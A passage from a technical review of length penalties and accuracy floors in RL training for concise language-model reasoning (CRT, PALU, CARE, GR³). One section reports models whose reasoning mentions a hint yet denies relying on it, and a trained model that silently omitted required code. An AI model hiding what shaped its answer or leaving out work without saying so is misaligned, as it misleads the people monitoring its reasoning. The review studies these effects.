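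This is also the main objection to strict priority. As Shakerinava and colleagues put it, the rule ranks "an infinitesimal increase in the first-priority objective" above a large increase in the second. Suppose one model is right 90.0% of the time using 8,000 tokens per question, and another is right 89.9% of the time using 500. Strict priority ranks the first model higher, although it uses 7.5 million more tokens per thousand questions to get one more right. On a thousand-question test, each model's measured accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so noise would often determine the ranking.

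A common reply is to allow some slack. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a traveller willing to arrive up to 20% later than the fastest possible time. For a reasoning model, the designer would accept any accuracy within, say, one point of the best available and choose the policy with the shortest outputs in that range.

*Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) approximates strict priority in practice by optimising length on a question only when every answer the model samples for it is right. A question can pass this test even if the model sometimes gets it wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time gets eight out of eight samples right 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and training can then push it towards shorter and possibly less reliable answers.

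### Minimising length above an accuracy floor

Another way to allow slack is to make brevity the objective and accuracy a constraint. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, argue for this because a combined reward treats correctness as "a tunable preference rather than an explicit constraint". At each step, their method, CRT, does the following:

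1. The current model and a frozen copy of the original answer the same batch of questions.
2. If the current model's accuracy is below the original's by more than a set tolerance, the update raises accuracy and ignores length.
3. Otherwise, the update shortens the answers and ignores accuracy.

If the original model gets 85% of the batch right and the tolerance is two percentage points, a current model at 84% is trained for shorter responses on that step, and one at 82% is trained for accuracy. Because accuracy is compared with the original model's, the designer doesn't have to choose an absolute target. A target that is too high leaves no room to shorten responses, and one that is too low lets the model drop reasoning it needs.

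Once shortening stalls, CRT swaps the roles and maximises accuracy while holding length near the level it has reached. The results give accuracy and average tokens:

| Model and tests | Before training | After CRT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K and MATH-500 | 84.8%, 3,428 | 85.4%, 2,499 |
| Same model, four other mathematics tests | 50.8%, 9,895 | 52.4%, 8,786 |
| Qwen3-4B, average | 65.8%, 2,473 | 63.0%, 1,361 |

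The smaller model kept its accuracy, but Qwen3-4B lost nearly three points. The floor applies to average accuracy on batches of training questions, so it can't guarantee accuracy on a test. Gains on some questions can also offset losses on others. On GSM8K, among the problems where the smaller model's answers got shorter, accuracy fell on 20% and rose on 24%. A designer who cares about a particular kind of question needs a floor for that kind.

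Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, apply the accuracy floor to each question separately. Their method, PALU, gives every question its own token budget, starting at 16,000, and cuts off answers that reach it. After each pass through the training data, PALU reduces a question's budget if at least 80% of its answers are right, and otherwise resets it to the maximum. Each reduction equals the gap between the longest correct answer and the median correct one, so budgets shrink faster where correct answers vary more in length.

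Gao and colleagues report 65% shorter output and 15% higher accuracy on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five tests. Hard questions keep the full budget under this rule, but a question the model always gets right can lose up to a fifth of its correct answers before the budget resets.

An accuracy floor also behaves differently from a product in the running example. Suppose the original model always writes A and the designer allows accuracy to fall from 90% to 88%. Each switch from A to B lowers the probability of a right answer by 0.6, so the model can write B at most 0.02 ÷ 0.6 = 1/30 of the time. Average length falls only from 8,000 tokens to 7,750. Maximising the product at α = 0.5 would make the model write B every time.

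An accuracy floor still implies an exchange rate between accuracy and length. Accuracy above the floor gets no weight, so the rule allows a two-point loss to save a single token, but no saving justifies falling below the floor. The designer still has to choose the tolerance, and *Correlated Proxies* objects that constrained training in general shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. Even so, a floor is easier to judge than α, because a designer can say what a two-point loss means without knowing how long the model's answers are.

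### Effects on whether the reasoning is honest

L and η depend only on the chance of a right answer and the length of the path, so training on their product can change other properties of the reasoning without affecting the score. One such property is whether the written reasoning includes what influenced the answer. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning rely on this.

Tests published in August 2026 used models trained on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's type of reward, which penalises length only in correct answers. The models then answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. The tests scored only cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and counted the reasoning as faithful if it included a statement that the answer depended on the hint.

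Faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty in all three models, which had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The more a model's answers on MATH-500 had shortened, the more often it disclosed in its reasoning that it had relied on the hint. When their reasoning had mentioned the hint, models trained with the penalty were also more likely to acknowledge this if asked afterwards.

Arora and Zanette reported the opposite, that length penalties reduce faithfulness. They searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so reasoning that mentioned the professor counted as faithful even if the model then claimed to have reasoned independently. When the later tests used a similar measure, they mostly reproduced the earlier figures. The disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as faithful. Whether the model says it relied on the hint seems the better measure,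 because a model that mentions a hint and denies relying on it is misleading its reader.

Shorter answers explain only part of the rise in faithfulness. Among answers of similar length, models trained with a stronger penalty were still more faithful. For the strongest penalty on Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the increase remained after accounting for length. The cause of the remaining increase is unknown, and the result may not extend to larger models or harsher penalties.

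The same training also produced shortcuts. Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one mistake. Before training, it usually checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. Afterwards, it sometimes checked a paragraph at a time, and its accuracy fell to 84%. In a programming task, the trained model made the requested change but often left out later parts of the code that it should have copied unchanged. Its reasoning gave no sign that it had decided to omit them.

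## How length relates to correctness, and what stronger penalties do

Whether a length penalty raises or lowers accuracy depends partly on which of a model's answers are long. The penalty favours correct answers when the model's wrong answers to a question are longer than its correct ones, but it works against correct answers when the model needs a long answer to get the question right.

Suppose a model answers a question with two kinds of path, equally often. One kind is right 80% of the time and the other 20%, so overall accuracy is 50%. One takes 2,000 tokens and the other 4,000. With the power law at α = 0.5 and a base length of 3,000, η is 1.225 for the shorter path and 0.866 for the longer one. After one round of reweighting by utility, accuracy is

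reliable path shorter: (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.173) ÷ (0.980 + 0.173) ≈ 0.71

reliable path longer: (0.8 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 0.245) ÷ (0.693 + 0.245) ≈ 0.64

Reweighting by correctness alone would give 0.68, so the same penalty adds three points when the reliable path is shorter and subtracts nearly four when it is longer. The covariance condition holds at any α in the first case. In the second, it fails when α is above 2, because 2^α then exceeds 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

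### Across questions, wrong answers are longer

Most published comparisons pool answers to many questions, and nearly all of these find that wrong answers are longer. In *R²PO*, wrong answers to grade-school problems were about a third longer than correct ones before training. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that wrong answers were longer on all three of its datasets for versions of Qwen3-8B trained with several efficiency methods. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), each of the ten best models wrote much longer answers to chemistry questions it never got right than to those it always got right.

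The pattern also appears in questions about what people in a story believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses on one such benchmark cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, although length separates right from wrong responses less clearly on another.

These comparisons don't show that a penalty would help, because hard questions draw answers that are both long and wrong. *Correct, Concise and Complete* itself shows that length rises with difficulty on MATH-500. Here is an invented example with ten attempts at each of two questions:

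| Question | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, averaging 2,000 tokens | 1, with 1,000 tokens |
| Hard | 2, averaging 10,000 tokens | 8, averaging 8,000 tokens |
| Both together | 11, averaging 3,455 tokens | 9, averaging 7,222 tokens |

On both questions the correct answers are longer than the wrong ones, but when the figures are pooled, the wrong answers are twice as long as the correct ones. A designer who relied on the pooled figures would add a length penalty, which would favour the wrong answers on each question.

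Token limits exaggerate the pattern by making some of the longest answers wrong however good their reasoning was.

### Within one question, the middle length does best

Testing the covariance condition requires comparing answers to the same question, which *To Think or Not to Think* does. For each question, the paper measures how many standard deviations each answer's length is from the average length of the model's correct answers. It then calculates accuracy at each relative length for three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on GSM8K and MATH-500.

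Accuracy varied with length mainly on questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer and was lower for both shorter and longer answers. On easier questions, accuracy was high at almost every length and dropped slightly for the longest answers. On harder questions, it was low at every length.

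Because the scale puts correct answers around zero by construction, the peak implies that wrong answers to these questions vary more in length than correct ones and are slightly longer on average. A mild penalty should then do little harm, or even help, because it discourages the longest wrong answers. A strong penalty should lower accuracy by pushing the model towards answers that are too short.

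*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) cites a similar finding by Su and colleagues (2025). For a fixed question and model, very short and very long answers were both less likely to be right.

A link between length and correctness doesn't prove that shortening an answer would correct it, because a mistake may cause the model to write more. *To Think or Not to Think* therefore also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward equal to the answer's mark minus its length divided by the length limit. Answers became shorter at every level of difficulty. Accuracy rose on a notable fraction of the questions that the original model had solved 25% to 75% of the time, and fell slightly on those it had nearly always solved.

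The researchers think that longer answers often reach a correct result and then overturn it. But the training also rewarded correctness, which could have raised accuracy by itself. Chance may also have contributed, because a question that a model happens to answer unusually badly or well in one sample will tend to have a more typical result in the next.

### Choosing the direction for each question

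Whether it is better to penalise or reward length varies, so CARE, the method in *To Think or Not to Think*, sets the direction for each question at each training step. It sorts the group's answers by length and favours the more accurate half. If the two halves are equally accurate, the reward depends only on correctness.

CARE's largest gain over plain GRPO was four percentage points, on the 2026 problems of HMMT, a mathematics contest. Qwen3-4B trained with CARE used 37% fewer tokens on average than the original model.

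The choice of direction is noisy, however. If each answer in a group of eight has a 50% chance of being right, whatever its length, the two halves have the same number of correct answers with probability 70 ÷ 256 ≈ 27%. The other 73% of the time, the direction is due to chance, and CARE still applies the length term at full strength. Over many steps these random effects should roughly cancel.

When every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, the halves tie and CARE's length term disappears. CARE therefore also avoids the full-strength length pressure that GRPO otherwise creates in such groups, which may explain part of its success.

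### When a model has to learn to use length

The answers a model writes today may also be a poor guide to the length it should learn to write. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether users' queries at Netflix were sensitive under the company's guidelines. They scored it by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases:

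| Training | Macro-F1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | about 300 |
| GRPO on correctness alone | 0.749 | about 170 |
| Length bonus for every answer | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Penalty for falling short of a target length | 0.760 | about 990 |
| Length bonus for correct answers only, up to a target | 0.851 | about 980 |

Training on correctness alone shortened the reasoning and left the model about as accurate as the untrained model was with no reasoning (0.748). A length penalty would have pushed it to shorten its reasoning further. But encouraging length wasn't enough to produce useful reasoning. When every answer could earn credit for length, the model wrote repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length, and when it lost points for falling short of the target, it padded its answers.

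Dong and colleagues explain that guessing improved faster than reasoning early in training, so GRPO suppressed the reasoning before the model had learned to use it. If so, a rule like CARE's, which favors shorter or longer answers depending on the current attempts, might also have favored shorter ones here. The benefit of reasoning also varied between tasks. When the same untrained model judged generated responses instead of queries, it scored 0.561 without reasoning and 0.520 with it.

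A model can also learn a false link between length and correctness from the answers that training uses. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu and colleagues rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers within 4,000 tokens, then left different kinds of answer out of the updates:

- Without any wrong answers, training could only compare short correct answers with long correct ones. After about 400 steps, the model's answers collapsed in length and it stopped reasoning.
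- Without long correct answers and short wrong ones, every short answer in the data was right and every long one wrong. The result was similar.
- Without long correct answers alone, the model wrote somewhat longer answers than under the full reward and was more accurate.

They also found that training only on questions the model solved at most half the time made its answers collapse, while training on easier questions was stable. They attribute the collapse to a length penalty for wrong answers, but their reward gives a wrong answer 0 at any length. A more likely cause is that correct answers to hard questions often exceed 4,000 tokens, so only the unusually short ones receive any reward.

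### Chen and colleagues' sweep

Chen and colleagues varied α in their own method, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Raising α from 0.5 to 2.0 halved accuracy on the 2024 AIME, from 26.67% to 13.33%, but reduced average length by only 8%, from 5,981 tokens to 5,492.

The test has 30 questions, so this is a fall from eight correct answers to four. The evidence that α = 0.5 is better is strongest if the two versions differ on exactly four questions, all in its favour. Even then, if the versions were equally good, all four would favour the same one with probability 2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5%.

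The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its main results give the method 33.33% on the same test with 6,660 tokens, and an appendix lists α = 0.5 for those runs too. Two results for what appears to be the same setting therefore differ by two questions and nearly 700 tokens. The two-question gap is half the accuracy loss that Chen and colleagues attribute to the stronger penalty.

With no length factor (α = 0), the model wrote 8,626 tokens on average and its accuracy was 10% lower, or about three questions if the 10% is in percentage points. Accuracy was therefore highest at a moderate α, though each point on this curve depends on only a few questions.

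A plausible cause of the loss at α = 2.0 is that the length penalty reversed the ranking of some paths. The training score multiplies a path's gain in log-likelihood by η. At α = 0.5, a path 1.41 times as long as another needs a gain 1.19 times as large to get the same score. At α = 2.0, it needs a gain twice as large, so ordinary differences in length can determine which path the model imitates.

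The limits on η may also explain why so few tokens were saved. If Chen and colleagues kept η between 0.5 and 2.0 during the sweep, a path at α = 2.0 reaches the upper limit at 71% of the base length, and shortening it further does not raise η. At α = 0.5, a path would have to shrink to 25% of the base length to reach the same limit.

### GR³'s sweep

The corresponding experiment for GR³ is much more informative. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at five values of α and sampled each AIME question 32 times. The table gives accuracy and average tokens, with their plain GRPO run for comparison:

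| α | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 34.9%, 6,316 | 27.4%, 5,927 | 75.2%, 1,754 | 83.0%, 848 |
| 0.50 | 40.5%, 7,923 | 29.6%, 7,399 | 82.3%, 3,245 | 87.1%, 1,705 |
| 0.33 | 45.2%, 8,381 | 32.8%, 8,137 | 81.6%, 4,153 | 89.3%, 2,214 |
| 0.20 | 45.1%, 10,174 | 32.4%, 10,250 | 83.0%, 4,887 | 88.9%, 2,838 |
| 0.10 | 43.2%, 10,759 | 31.7%, 10,701 | 83.0%, 6,235 | 88.2%, 3,419 |
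| Plain GRPO | 39.6%, 13,054 | 31.4%, 12,985 | 81.9%, 9,917 | 85.6%, 7,138 |

As the penalty weakens, accuracy rises steeply until α is between 0.5 and 0.33, then levels off, falling slightly on three of the four tests. On the 2024 AIME, increasing α from 0.10 to 0.33 cut 2,378 tokens, and accuracy rose by two points. Increasing it further to 1.00 cut another 2,065 tokens, but accuracy fell by 10.3 points.

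Each AIME score is based on 960 answers, so the standard error from sampling is at most √(0.25 ÷ 960) ≈ 1.6 percentage points. The ten-point loss is far larger than that, but the two-point gain could be chance. Li and colleagues report one run at each α, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

The loss can't have come from wrong answers ranking above correct ones, because the marks were 0 or 1 and every correct answer outscored every wrong one. It also can't have come from a length penalty in groups where the answers are all wrong or all right, because GR³ gives every answer 0 in the first case and discards the group in the second.

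Sign reversal is still possible. If most correct answers are about average in length, a correct answer twice that length earns less than the group's mean reward once the share of correct answers exceeds (1 + α) ÷ (1 + 2α). That threshold is 92% at α = 0.10, 80% at 0.33 and 67% at 1.00, so a stronger penalty discourages long correct answers on more questions. The model may also have switched to brief approaches that fail more often but earn a higher average reward.

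*ExpThink* (2026) varies the reward for correct answers that are too long. When these answers earned 0, the same as wrong answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write very short answers and lost accuracy. Raising the reward to 0.3 restored some of the lost accuracy. At 0.5, the best setting, the model scored 82.2% on MATH-500 with 1,417 tokens and 28.8% on the 2024 AIME with 5,350 tokens.

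### The study of optimal reasoning length

Nohara and colleagues looked for the same curve across several methods. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model separately with Arora and Zanette's reward, ALP and DRPO, each at several strengths. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base with ALP. For each model and type of task, every run had the same number of steps and the same 16,000-token limit.

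In many cases accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. With Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME, the best ALP run scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens, while the run with no penalty scored 19.5% at over 12,000. The DeepSeek model's accuracy peaked in this way on all four mathematics tests and on two programming tests. But with Qwen3-1.7B, the run with no penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised run.

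To explain the decline at long lengths, they sampled many answers to each question and checked whether the most common one was right. Suppose a model with short reasoning gives the right answer four times in ten and the same wrong answer the other six times. A model with longer reasoning is also right four times in ten, but its six wrong answers are all different. Both models are right 40% of the time, but only the second model's most common answer is correct.

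In the experiments, the most common answer kept improving with length even where single answers stopped improving or got worse, because single answers became more scattered. The best penalty therefore depends on how people use the model. A middle length suits people who take one answer, while people who sample several and take a vote can benefit from a weaker penalty, though this uses more tokens.

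The effect of a length penalty also depends on the token limit in the test. Wu and colleagues found that Kimi k1.5's reward did best when answers had to fit in 2,000 tokens, but damaged the model's reasoning when the limit was 32,000.

The DRPO runs help narrow down why accuracy falls at short lengths. DRPO never gives a correct answer a negative weight, yet accuracy still dropped when its length weighting was strong. A strong length preference can therefore reduce accuracy even when no correct answer gets a negative weight.

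### Telling the causes apart

None of these experiments measures the covariance of L and S or counts reversed pairs during training. An accuracy loss could therefore come from order reversal, from sign reversal or from the pressure that GRPO creates in uniform groups.

GR³ comes closest. It reports that top-scoring answers keep a positive advantage less often as more of a group is correct, with a slight drop at α = 0.05 and a much larger one at α = 5. It also tracks how often a top-scoring answer of average length would stay at or above the group mean during training. Both measurements concern sign reversal, but neither shows that sign reversal caused the lower accuracy at α = 1.00.

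*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* defines collapse by two symptoms, reasoning shorter than a threshold (such as 500 tokens on MATH-500) and accuracy at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. Any of the three causes could produce those symptoms, and so could a change in which questions dominate training. In the DLER experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the model eventually answered nearly 40% of the questions in a batch correctly on all 16 attempts. When such questions dominated, its answers became much shorter than the limit required.

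To test this directly, researchers would set aside 300 questions and, every 50 training steps, sample 16 paths per question without showing the model the answer. They would record each path's length, training score, advantage and L(z). They need L(z) because the covariance can never be negative when marks are 0 or 1. GR³'s training used 128 questions with 16 answers each per step, so each check would generate as much text as about 2.3 training steps and add roughly 5% to the total text generated.

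Each cause predicts a different result:

| Cause | Sign before accuracy falls | Change that should prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Order reversal | More reversed pairs, and eventually a negative covariance | Weaken the length factor where it reverses a pair |
| Sign reversal | Few reversed pairs, but many correct answers with negative advantages | Set those advantages to zero |
| Pressure in uniform groups | Most of the pressure to shorten comes from groups that are all right or all wrong | Leave those groups out |

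Chen and colleagues' method needs a second set of measurements on the paths written with the answer in view, because it uses its score to choose among them. For a method that uses marks of 0 or 1, researchers should also compare approaches, for example by stopping each path after its first few hundred tokens, letting the model finish it several times, and checking whether the openings with the highest average reward are also the most accurate.

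More than one of these signs may appear in the same run, so making the changes in the last column one at a time would give the strongest evidence. For example, if setting negative advantages to zero restored the ten points that GR³ lost at α = 1.00, sign reversal would be the main cause. If it restored only two, most of the loss would have another cause, such as a shift to brief approaches.
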